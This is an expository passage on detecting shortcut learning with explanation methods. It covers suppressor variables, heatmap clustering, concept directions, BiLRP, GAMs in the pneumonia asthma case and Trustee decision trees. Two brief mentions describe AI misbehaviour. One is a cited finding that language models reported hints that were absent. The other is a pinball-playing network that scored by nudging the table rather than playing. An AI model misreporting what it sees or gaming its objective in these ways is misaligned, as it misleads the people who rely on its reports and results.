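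Results from other user studies are mixed too. LIME seemed to help in the wolf and husky experiment, but that study had no comparison group. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a better-controlled experiment with a similar biased classifier, in which participants had to learn to predict its decisions. One group saw uninformative explanations, to control for the possibility that any explanation makes people pay more attention. That group made worse predictions than people who saw no explanation. Bad heatmaps can therefore mislead people, because they try to learn from them.

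### Features that help without predicting anything

Some highlighted features affect the model's output but aren't shortcuts. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading. Age improves the predictions, although age alone gives no information about whether someone has the disease. A feature like this is called a suppressor variable.

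The smallest example has two features. The label z is +1 or −1. The first feature is the label plus a disturbance η, and the second is the disturbance alone:

x₁ = z + η, x₂ = η

Let η also be +1 or −1, independently of the label. The model x₁ − x₂ then recovers the label exactly. The last two columns give Shapley values, calculated with the formula for linear models with independent features. Both features have an average of zero.

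| Label z | Disturbance η | x₁ | x₂ | Output x₁ − x₂ | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 1 | +1 | 2 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | +1 |

The feature x₂ is useless on its own because each of its values occurs equally often with both labels. The feature x₁ determines the label in the first and last rows but is 0 in the other two, so a model that uses only x₁ is right at most 75% of the time. Any perfect model therefore has to use x₂. In the two middle rows, x₂ gets all the credit, although it carries no information about the label by itself. Shapley values that account for the correlation between the features still give it half the credit in those rows.

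*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a more general version of this example with normally distributed noise. Gradients, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations all give the suppressor some importance. In some datasets, the suppressor's weight is more than twice that of the informative feature, so looking only at the top-ranked features doesn't reliably exclude suppressors.

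The methods that gave it zero all use both the model and statistics of the training data. One of them, Pattern, scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output, which measures whether the two rise and fall together. In the table, that covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) addresses the same problem for more complex models.

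Whether crediting x₂ is a mistake depends on what "important" means. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on the model's decision from its statistical relation to the label, and argues that only features statistically related to the label should count as important. That definition is too strict for someone who wants to know what the model depends on. Changing x₂ while keeping x₁ fixed changes the output, so an explanation that gives x₂ no credit would hide that dependence.

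Attribution to a watermark is not evidence that a model has learned a shortcut. If a translucent watermark covers part of an animal, a good model may use the watermark's pixels to work out what lies underneath. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about hiring, where a model that gives weight to an applicant's sex may be exploiting it or may be removing its influence from the other features. The attribution looks the same in both cases, but the right response is different.

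### One watermark, three training sets

Suppression is one possible reason a heatmap highlights a watermark that isn't a shortcut. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested it against three others: that the watermark indicates the class, that the model has never seen a watermark before, and that the watermark is simply conspicuous.

They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the class-linked version, a translucent watermark covered the upper part of the image in 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of the pictures of each animal. The third version had no watermarks. They trained convolutional networks on each version and tested every network on all three versions. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random dog picture as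 more dog-like than a random cat picture. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Training data | Tested on class-linked | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The class-linked models' score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once the watermark no longer indicated the class, which shows that they had used it as a shortcut. The balanced models scored about the same in every test.

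If heatmaps showed what a model had learned, the watermark should have stood out mainly in the heatmaps of the class-linked models. Clark and colleagues tested this with Integrated Gradients, two variants of LRP, a gradient-based version of SHAP and an older method called Deconvolution. They divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average importance of all pixels in the image. With Integrated Gradients on watermarked dog pictures, this ratio was 1.80 for the class-linked models, 1.64 for the balanced models and 2.31 for the models trained without watermarks. On the same pictures without the watermark, it was between 1.04 and 1.20.

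Across all models and images, whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. Whether the training data was class-linked or balanced explained at most 3%. This effect of the training data was statistically significant but far too small to see in a single heatmap.

Clark and colleagues also applied an edge-detection filter, which compares each pixel with its four neighbours and uses no model or training data. The filter highlighted the watermark in dog pictures about as strongly as Integrated Gradients did for the balanced models, with a ratio of 1.58 compared with 1.64.

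In another test they inverted the colour encoding, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest. The pictures contained the same information, and models trained on them performed as well as before. But the SHAP method and one LRP variant now assigned less importance to the watermark than to the same area without it. So did Integrated Gradients for the class-linked and balanced models. Deconvolution and the other LRP variant still highlighted the watermark.

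The choice of baseline probably explains much of this reversal. The SHAP method used an input of zeros as its baseline, and zero is black in the usual encoding but white in the inverted one. A bright watermark is far from black but close to white, so its scores shrink under the inverted encoding, just as a black label disappears with a black baseline. The test is strong evidence against using these methods with default settings, but weaker evidence against attribution in general.

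A second experiment replaced the watermark with the lightness of the whole image. In the class-linked version, half of the animal pictures were darker than normal and half of the vehicle pictures were lighter. The scores of models trained on this version fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced data, a larger drop than with the watermark. Yet for four of the five methods, the importance of lightness again depended mostly on how bright the test image was. The exception, deconvolution, correctly gave altered lightness extra importance only in the class-linked models.

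### How far the sceptical conclusion goes

Clark and colleagues conclude that these heatmaps depend mainly on how conspicuous parts of an image are, not on what the model has learned. They suggest that the horse watermark may have stood out for the same reason. Their experiment shows that a highlighted watermark is poor evidence of a shortcut, but several features of the design limit the broader conclusion.

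Most importantly, the analysis ignored the sign of the scores. Suppose two watermark pixels score +3 and +3 in one model, where both push towards "dog", and +3 and −3 in another, where they cancel out. The average absolute score is 3 in both models, but the sums are 6 and 0. The watermark should consistently push a class-linked model towards "dog", but there is no reason to expect this in a balanced model. Signed totals might therefore have separated the two much better.

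The watermark also disturbed the predictions of models trained without it. Their AUROC was 0.90 on unmarked pictures and 0.87 when half of the pictures had the watermark. A heatmap that highlights the watermark correctly shows this influence, so it is not a clear case of false attribution, even though these models had not learned the watermark as a shortcut.

The original horse study also contains a counterexample. The copyright tag stood out in the Fisher vector model's heatmap but not in the neural network's. Both heatmaps were for the same photograph, so the tag's conspicuousness alone can't explain the difference. But these were two very different types of model, whereas Clark and colleagues compared networks that differed only in their training data. Their comparison is the harder test, and closer to what a developer needs when checking whether a repair has worked.

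The 2026 study tested only small, standard convolutional networks, ran every method with default settings, and included no concept-based methods. Nobody seems to have published a replication or a reply yet. The study's results are consistent with the high false-alarm scores that Adebayo and colleagues found with other images and a larger network, so they are unlikely to be peculiar to one dataset.

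### Confirming, clearing and finding

Together, the two studies support using explanations to investigate a visible signal that someone already suspects. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the heatmap on images that contain the signal, for the class it would indicate. But a highlighted tag doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut, since a normal model's heatmap may look the same. To establish which models did, both teams changed the images and checked how the predictions or accuracy responded.

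Explanations can't show that a model is free of shortcuts. In the blur experiments, models could depend heavily on a signal that barely appeared in their heatmaps. The normal models in that study were known to be free of only the three signals tested, and Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets may contain others.

People may also accept a model too readily because an explanation looks convincing. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) reports an online experiment in which participants judged a discriminatory model from explanations with one of three levels of "trust junk", meaning content that raises trust without justifying it. As the title indicates, this content led to unjustified support for the model.

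Demanding more warnings from an explanation can also produce false ones. Mehta (2026) found in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* that language models instructed to report hints in a question also reported hints that weren't there.

The results are discouraging for finding unknown shortcuts, but the main test was close to a worst case because it assumed that the engineer sees only images without the signal. In practice, a common signal will appear in almost any sample. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag, so someone who examined ten at random would have had an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of seeing at least one. For a signal on 1% of the images, the chance would be only about 10%. Someone who sees the signal still has to realise that it matters.

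Newer benchmarks vary how strong or widespread the planted signal is, which could show where detection starts to fail. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) places pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds. The shortcut is a coloured square, the type of background or a tint over the whole image, and each is correlated with the label at several strengths. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) varies how many training pictures of dogs contain a patch. It then adds the patch to pictures of ships and checks whether the influential training images contain the patch and whether the highlighted pixels fall on it.

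*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) describes a benchmark of handwritten digits in which every image has a grey patch in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the patch indicates the digit. The patch is there whether or not its shade is informative, so its presence in a heatmap means little. Adebayo and colleagues cite an experiment on text classifiers in which how well attribution methods worked depended on the task and the type of shortcut.

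The most encouraging result for finding unknown shortcuts comes from audio classification. In the experiment with applause and laughter, *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* automated the search for patterns across individual explanations. The researchers extracted the segments of each recording that explained the classifier's decision, used several audio-language models to describe them in words, and used a language model to find recurring descriptions. Laughter emerged as a recurring concept in the explanations for "applause", although nobody had named it in advance. A person still had to decide that laughter was not a good reason to predict applause, but could check a short list of concepts instead of thousands of recordings.

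## Searching a whole dataset for recurring shortcuts

A person who reads explanations one at a time can easily miss a rare shortcut. If a mark appears on 1% of the images, a person has to view 299 randomly chosen heatmaps to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even then, a single highlighted corner looks like an accident. People also miss patterns they have seen many times. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes of the PASCAL VOC photographs and still overlooked a shortcut that their neural network used for aeroplanes. They found it only when a program sorted the heatmaps into groups.

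### Grouping heatmaps by similarity

The program, called spectral relevance analysis or SpRAy, looks for explanations that resemble one another:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of interest, such as all photographs of horses.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to one small, common size, which makes them faster and statistically easier to compare.
3. Build a graph with one point per heatmap and strong links between similar heatmaps, and divide it into clusters.
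4. Use the graph's eigenvalues to judge how many well-separated clusters there are.
5. Show the clusters to a person, if useful as a two-dimensional map.

The eigenvalues are numbers calculated from the strengths of the links. In the simplest version, the number of zeros among them equals the number of groups that have no links to each other. Suppose four heatmaps resemble one another, two others resemble each other, every link within a group has strength 1, and no links connect the groups. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0, 2, 4, 4 and 4, and the two zeros indicate two groups. Real groups are rarely completely separate. A single link of strength 0.1 between the groups raises the second eigenvalue to about 0.07, but the third stays close to 2. The large gap between the second and third eigenvalues, called the eigengap, still indicates two groups.

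SpRAy found four strategies for recognising a horse in the Fisher vector model, the older classifier that relied on a copyright tag. One cluster of heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures. The tag probably formed two clusters because shrinking pictures of different shapes to the same size puts it in different places.

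The aeroplane shortcut came from the preprocessing. The neural network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. When the researchers padded the images differently, the network's output changed strongly. Nobody could have found this shortcut by looking through the original photographs, because the padding wasn't in them.

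SpRAy groups heatmaps rather than images because images can resemble each other in ways that the model doesn't use. But it can't tell a good strategy from a bad one. A person has to decide whether riders or hurdles, for example, are acceptable evidence of a horse. The answer can depend on what the model is for. Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined a network that played a video pinball game, and its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers. The network had learned to score without limit by nudging the table so that the ball kept rolling over a switch. This is a sensible way to win the video game, but a real pinball machine would end the turn after a few such nudges.

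### Looking inside the network

Heatmap clusters reveal shortcuts that tend to appear in the same place. A ruler next to a mole can lie on any side and at any angle, so the heatmaps of two photographs with rulers may have little in common. Searching the relevance of hidden neurons avoids this problem. LRP assigns relevance to the neurons in every hidden layer as it works back to the pixels. If we keep only each neuron's highest relevance anywhere in the image, we get a table with one row per image and one column per neuron.

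Researchers can compare the rows of this table to find groups of images for which the network uses similar features. They can also compare the columns to find neurons that the network uses differently from the rest, which may represent unusual concepts. To learn what such a neuron responds to, they look at the images that activate it most, or those in which it matters most to the prediction.

In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) tried both searches as part of Reveal2Revise, a procedure for finding shortcuts, modelling them, correcting the network and testing it again. They used three medical image datasets that already contained suspicious objects, or artefacts, and one dataset of heart recordings, and planted an artefact in a single class of each dataset.

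| Dataset | Task | Artefacts already present | Planted artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019, 25,331 skin images | Eight kinds of skin lesion | Rulers, plasters, skin markers, reflections | Black microscope-like circle in 20% of melanomas |
| HyperKvasir, 10,662 images of the digestive tract | Disease or no disease | Insertion tubes, mainly without disease | Timestamp in 10% of disease images |
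| CheXpert, 28,878 chest X-rays | Enlarged heart or not | Pacemakers, mainly with enlarged hearts | Extra brightness in 10% of enlarged hearts |
| PTB-XL, 21,837 heart recordings (ECGs) | 23 heart conditions | None examined | Noise in one channel in 50% of cases of a thickened heart chamber |

The networks learned to use the planted artefacts. Putting the black circle on every test image of the skin dataset lowered the accuracy of a ResNet50, a standard image network, from 0.87 to 0.28. Adding noise to every heart recording lowered accuracy only from 0.96 to 0.94, but the false positive rate for the thickened chamber rose from zero to 43%.

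Clustering the heatmaps of melanoma images revealed the black circle. Images with rulers were scattered across these clusters but formed their own cluster when the researchers compared relevance in a hidden layer. The same search found plasters in images of ordinary moles, and reflections and skin markers in images of another benign growth. Comparing neurons also revealed rulers, along with white hairs and a bluish tint.

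An unusual cluster may be a shortcut, but Pahde and colleagues point out that it can also be medically valid reasoning that the network rarely uses. Someone with medical knowledge has to decide, for example, whether a bluish tint comes from the camera or from the lesion. The search should also cover one class at a time, because otherwise the clusters may just correspond to the classes.

### Using a direction to label the affected images

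A cluster usually contains only some of the affected images, but testing or repairing a model may require labels for all of them. A single neuron is often a poor detector, because it may respond to several unrelated things, and several neurons may share one concept. Pahde and colleagues therefore also used concept directions. They trained a linear classifier to separate a layer's activations for images with the artefact from those for images without it. The classifier's weights h are the concept direction, and every image gets a bias score:

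bias score = h · a(x)

Here a(x) is the list of activations for image x. Suppose a layer has two neurons and h = (0.6, 0.8). An image with activations (2, 5) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2, and an image with activations (3, 1) scores 2.6, so the first is more likely to contain the artefact. A person checks the highest-scoring images that have no artefact label yet, corrects the labels, refits the direction and repeats the process.

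The next table compares concept directions with the best single neuron in the third block of the ResNet50. Here the AUROC measures how well each one ranks images with the artefact above those without it. Average precision is the share of images with the artefact from the top of the list down to each position where such an image appears, averaged over those positions.

| Artefact | Direction: AUROC | Direction: average precision | Neuron: AUROC | Neuron: average precision |
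|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaster | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Ruler | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Black circle | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Timestamp | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Pacemaker | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Brightness | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The pacemaker neuron shows why the AUROC alone can mislead. If 50 of 1,000 X-rays contain a pacemaker, an AUROC of 0.94 means that a pacemaker image ranks, on average, below about 6% of the 950 images without one, or 57 images. A person working down the list would mostly see X-rays without pacemakers.

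Directions did better than single neurons in most comparisons, but the results depended on the layer. In VGG16, an older image network, the average precision for pacemakers rose from 0.16 in an early layer to 0.87 in a later one. In the last block of the ResNet50, the best neuron for pacemakers reached 0.95, compared with 0.77 for the direction.

These scores measure how well the method labels an artefact that someone has already identified. The researchers used existing artefact labels both to fit the directions and to choose the best neurons, so the table doesn't show how often the method would discover an unknown shortcut. The scores may slightly understate the labelling quality, because some of the highest-scoring "clean" images contained a ruler or a pacemaker that the original annotators had missed.

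Researchers can also use a direction to highlight the artefact in an image. This worked fairly well for the timestamp, with up to 74% of the relevance in the ResNet50 falling on the timestamp's true area. For the black circle, the highlighted area hardly overlapped with the area the researchers had marked, because the networks responded to the circle's edge rather than the whole dark region.

### When the shortcut is the normal case

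A search for outliers assumes that most of the data is clean. In the ECG experiment, half of the recordings in the affected class contained the planted noise. These recordings formed a coherent group, but it was too large to stand out. The neurons that responded to the noise were still detectable as outliers because they were compared with other neurons.

The researchers also used PCX, which divides the relevance patterns of a class into a few typical strategies, or prototypes, without looking for outliers. One prototype was clearly based on the noise, and it covered 50% of the test data, the same share in which the researchers had planted it. Someone who inspects only the unusual clusters would miss such a strategy, so the large clusters should be inspected too.

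Even PCX prototypes can miss a shortcut. A vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a series of patches, relied heavily on the planted timestamp. Its accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.42 when every test image had one, yet none of its PCX prototypes focused mainly on the timestamp. Brightness caused the opposite problem to the ECG noise in VGG16. The brightened X-rays formed a clear outlier cluster, but no neuron stood out, and the example images for the relevant neurons didn't make the cause obvious.

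If all the recordings in a class had contained the noise, they might have formed a single group, with no clean recordings for comparison. Pahde and colleagues never planted an artefact in more than half of a class, so their experiments don't show whether comparing neurons would still work if the whole class were affected. Other methods look for what the explanations have in common, and these can work even if every example is affected.

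### Models trained without labels

Many developers now build classifiers on a foundation model, a large network that someone else has trained on broad data. Much of this training uses no task labels. The network learns to turn each image into a list of numbers called a representation, so that related images get similar lists. If the similarity depends on the wrong features, every classifier built on the model can have the same problem.

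*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) explains the similarity between two images, because there is no predicted class to explain at this stage. The method, BiLRP, extends LRP to pairs of images by dividing the similarity score among pairs of features, one from each image. If the largest contributions connect a caption in one X-ray to a caption in the other, the network gives the X-rays a high similarity score because both contain text.

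One study built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a network trained on medical images. Its dataset combined 2,597 X-rays without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 X-rays from a mixed collection on GitHub, which contained all the COVID-19 cases. The classifier had a balanced accuracy of 88.6% overall. It classified every NIH image correctly, but its balanced accuracy on the GitHub images was only 75.2%, and it wrongly flagged 40% of the GitHub patients without COVID-19. BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP represented pairs of COVID-19 images as similar largely because of written annotations. This finding required no information about which collection an image came from.

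General-purpose models had similar problems. For two pictures of garbage trucks, CLIP, which learned by matching pictures with text, relied on a logo in the corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the truck. For pictures of fish, all three responded to the people in the photographs, not the fish. The researchers then took classifiers built on these models and tested them on data in which the logo or the presence of people no longer helped identify the class.

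| Model | Task | Original accuracy | Changed test | Accuracy on changed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 8 kinds of truck | 85.0% | Logo on every image | 80.5% |
| SimCLR | 16 kinds of fish | 82.2% | Only images with people, classes rebalanced | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 16 kinds of fish | 83.1% | Only images with people, classes rebalanced | 75.6% |

Part of the drop in accuracy may occur because fish are harder to identify in photographs with people, rather than because of a shortcut. This difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since a network trained with labels was generally more stable on the same tests.

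Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these shortcuts mainly to the training methods. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same picture, and they can often do this by detecting a person in the centre. CLIP learns to match images with text, so reading the text in an image helps it. This explanation is plausible, but CLIP was also trained on different data, so comparing it with the other two doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

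BiLRP requires a lot of manual work. The 535 GitHub images alone form 142,845 pairs, so someone has to choose which ones to examine. They also have to judge whether a shortcut is a problem for a later task. Detecting people is useful in many applications, but it is a problem here because the models make too little use of the fish. BiLRP can still reveal an annotation that appears in every image of a class, because it explains the features that images share and doesn't depend on finding an unusual group.

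The same paper covers anomaly detectors, which learn what normal products look like and flag anything different. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found that every such model it examined showed Clever Hans behaviour in at least some cases, and that the behaviour differed between models. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a simple detector that scores a product image by its squared pixel distance to the nearest images of intact products. It worked well on five kinds of product, including bottles and pills.

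The detector's heatmaps mostly highlighted the real defects, but part of the score came from the background. To find out why, the researchers converted each image into frequencies and back again before the detector processed it. This didn't change the detector's output, but it let LRP divide the score between coarse shapes (low frequencies) and fine detail (high frequencies). The explanations, averaged over all the defective test images, showed that the detector relied on fine detail unrelated to the defects.

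The researchers then shrank the images with a better method that smooths out jagged detail. The F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%, because the smoother images were closer to the normal ones and more defective products fell below the threshold. The average revealed this weakness, which a search for outliers could easily have missed because it affected the images generally. An engineer still had to recognise that the fine detail was irrelevant, because some real defects, such as hairline scratches, also appear as fine detail.

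### Describing what the explanations have in common

The applause and laughter experiment is a stricter test because every training clip of the target sound also contained the background sound. The method in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* finds the most important 10% of each clip by silencing different combinations of tenth-of-a-second segments. Six audio-language models then describe that 10%. For each audio model, a language model reads the descriptions of 30 clips per class and proposes five concepts that recur in that class but not in the others. The method keeps only concepts that came from the descriptions of at least three of the six audio models.

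The researchers concluded that the classifier had learned a shortcut if it did significantly worse on clips without the background sound. The scores below are balanced accuracies, with all non-target sounds grouped into one class.

| Target and background | With background | Without background | Background concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" (5 of 6) |
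| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male Speech" (5 of 6) |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" (4 of 6) |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous Sound" (3 of 6) |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |

The method clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts. It described the fourth, wind, only as "Continuous Sound", which is too vague to identify the sound, although someone could identify it by listening to the clips. The method raised no false alarms about the planted sounds in the models that hadn't learned a shortcut.

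That last result is weaker than it looks, since the method could have reported laughter just because it was in the clips, whether or not the classifier used it. Five of the six models without a learned shortcut had been trained on clips that lacked the background sound, so the method had little opportunity to make this mistake with them. Only the dog classifier was a proper test, because its training clips contained clocks but it didn't rely on them. The method didn't report clocks, which is encouraging, but a classifier that doesn't use clearly audible laughter would be a harder test.

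People also have to check the descriptions the method produces. For a classifier trained on applause without laughter, it returned "Explosion", apparently because the audio models misidentified the clapping. It also returned "Crowd Noise" and "Beep". Of the 30 applause clips, 21 had crowd-related labels and 15 had music-related labels, and music that cuts off abruptly can sound like a beep. Crowd noise and music could therefore be additional shortcuts, but nobody has removed them from the clips to find out.

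### Several patterns behind one attribute

A shortcut can also take different forms in different images. A network that uses a patient's sex as a cue might rely on one part of the X-ray for some patients and another part for others. The method in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* combines the evidence from all images into one map, which can hide these differences. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps a separate map for each image and then groups the maps.

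Their method needs three networks. The first is the one under investigation. The second predicts a known attribute, such as the patient's sex. The third performs the original task but learned from data in which the attribute was about equally common in both classes. For each image, the researchers divide the three heatmaps into the same grid and rank the squares by importance. They then calculate:

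shortcut score = correlation between (u − û) and (v − v̂)

The vector u contains the ranks from the network under investigation, and v contains those from the attribute network. û and v̂ are the best linear predictions of u and v from the balanced network's ranks. A high score means that the first two networks emphasise the same places even after accounting for what the balanced network emphasises. A similar calculation finds the places that the first network and the balanced one both emphasise. The researchers group the resulting maps into eight recurring patterns.

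The tests used five datasets with deliberately biased training data. In one, the task was to recognise blond hair, and 90% of the blond people were women while 90% of the others were men. The task maps highlighted the hair, while the shortcut maps highlighted the lower part of the picture, including clothing and background. Of the ten most typical images in one group, nine showed men, eight showed blond people, and the network got nine wrong. On chest X-rays, where the task was to find fluid around the lungs and the shortcut attribute was sex, the shortcut maps highlighted the breast shadow and areas below the lungs.

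The groups helped locate errors. The researchers measured each group's error rate on half of the test images and used it to rank the other half by risk of error. The 20% of images ranked riskiest contained well over 20% of the errors on all five datasets.

The evidence that the highlighted regions caused those errors is mixed. Achara and colleagues masked the shortcut regions and measured the accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups. The gap shrank in 5 of the 20 combinations of dataset, network and map type, and grew in the other 15. This doesn't refute the maps, because masking makes images look unnatural. Weakening the shortcut regions and strengthening the task regions inside the network narrowed the gap in 19 of the 20 cases, though sometimes only slightly. The maps can also mislead, because a square can get a high shortcut value if both networks assign it unusually low importance.

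Unlike a search for outliers, this method can handle a shortcut that affects most of a class, because it compares two networks instead of comparing each image with the rest. The network being examined was trained on data in which the attribute matched the label in 80% to 98% of cases. But someone has to name the attribute before the search begins, and each attribute requires a separate analysis. Training the balanced network also requires enough images in which the attribute and label don't match. If every X-ray from one hospital showed disease and every X-ray from another did not, there would be no such images.

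## Reading the whole model through a simpler one

Attributions explain one prediction at a time, so learning a model's general rules from them requires comparing many explanations. This is unnecessary for models whose rules a person can read directly. In a medical project in the 1990s, researchers reading such rules found a dangerous pattern that the project's most accurate models had almost certainly learned too.

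### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features.

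Another method in the project produced if-then rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But using a model with this pattern to decide whom to send home would deny patients with asthma the care that had kept them alive. Held-out data could not reveal the problem, because the patients in it had received the same care.

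The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned the pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as deleting the asthma column, but decided against using the networks on patients because nobody could tell what similar patterns the networks contained. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive treatment. The project chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but correcting it meant changing a single weight.

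### One curve per feature

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. They used a generalized additive model (GAM), which is more flexible than logistic regression but still readable:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here p is the predicted probability of death, β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve that converts one feature into points of risk. A doctor can see from the age curve how many points the model adds at 50 or at 85. For a yes/no feature such as asthma, the curve has only two values. The model also includes ten terms for pairs of features, displayed as coloured grids.

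Suppose β₀ is −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%, and all of a patient's features except asthma contribute zero. If the asthma curve subtracts 0.5 points, the total is −2.7 and the predicted risk falls to 6%. If a doctor redraws the curve so that asthma adds 0.5 points, the risk rises to 15%.

The readable model lost no accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.857 compared with 0.846 for a random forest (many decision trees that vote) and 0.843 for logistic regression. Its asthma curve immediately showed the old pattern of lower predicted risk. The curves for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed lower risk, which the researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not yet investigated.

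The heart rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and when the researchers checked the records, they found no patients with a recorded rate in that range. Someone had apparently entered every normal rate as zero, the value that also stood for "not measured".

These curves are the model itself, so they describe it faithfully, but they don't explain why a pattern exists. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes a GAM trained on data from 26,564 children to predict who would receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The predicted risk dipped slightly between 103 and 104°F. A physician on the team suspected that doctors had waited to see whether fever medicine worked, so some children were treated after the period the labels covered. The physician flattened the dip so that the model would not make these children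 look healthier than they were. This edit relied on medical judgment, because the data alone could not show what the curve should have been.

Another option is to give the model the missing information. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) argues that if the pneumonia data had a column for the care patients received, a retrained model would probably show that asthma by itself raises the risk. This is plausible, but the data would have to include some patients with asthma who did not get the extra care. Otherwise, the model cannot separate the effect of asthma from the effect of the care.

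Readable models work best when their features are meaningful. Network traffic often reaches a model as hundreds of raw bytes, and a curve for the fiftieth byte is not very informative. *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!* (Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), an editorial by the developers of a tool called Trustee, argues that even experts often can't agree on which features to use for networking problems. Their approach is therefore to let developers train a black box, a model whose workings people can't read, and then copy it into a readable one.

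### How Trustee copies a black box

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, introduced Trustee as a way to turn any classifier into a small decision tree. A decision tree asks a series of yes/no questions about the features, and each path from the first question to a final answer, or leaf, is a branch that a person can read as a rule. Trustee needs only the training inputs and the black box's outputs:

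1. Run the black box on the training inputs and use its outputs as the labels, in place of the true ones.
2. Draw a random sample, typically 30% of the data, and split it into a training part and a test part.
3. Fit a decision tree to the training part.
4. Find the inputs in the test part on which the tree and the black box disagree. Add them to the data again with the black box's answers, so that later samples contain more of them.
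5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, typically 50 times, and keep the tree with the highest fidelity.
6. Prune this tree to the k branches that handle the most inputs, for example the top ten.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6, typically ten times, and keep the pruned tree that agrees most with the others.

Steps 2 to 5 form the inner loop, which searches for a faithful tree. The outer loop, in step 7, guards against returning a tree shaped by an unlucky sample. Suppose it produces three trees. A and B give the same answer on 95% of inputs, A and C on 90%, and B and C on 80%. The average agreement is 92.5% for A, 87.5% for B and 85% for C, so Trustee returns A. When Jacobs and colleagues switched off the outer loop and ran Trustee 50 times on one model, most of the trees agreed closely, but a few had an average agreement of only about 80%.

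Fidelity differs from accuracy because a faithful copy also repeats the black box's mistakes. Jacobs and colleagues measure it with an F1 score, counting the black box's answers as the correct ones. For models that output a number, they use R², which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a tree that does no better than always giving the average output.

An expert has to interpret the trees that Trustee produces. A tree that needs only two or three features may indicate a shortcut, or the task may just be easy.

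### Three bytes that identified a VPN

A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through an encrypted connection. Jacobs and colleagues examined a published neural network that distinguished VPN traffic from other traffic with a reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. Its input was the first 784 bytes of each recorded session. Trustee approximated the network with a three-split decision tree that reproduced all of the network's decisions on the test data, a fidelity of 1.00.

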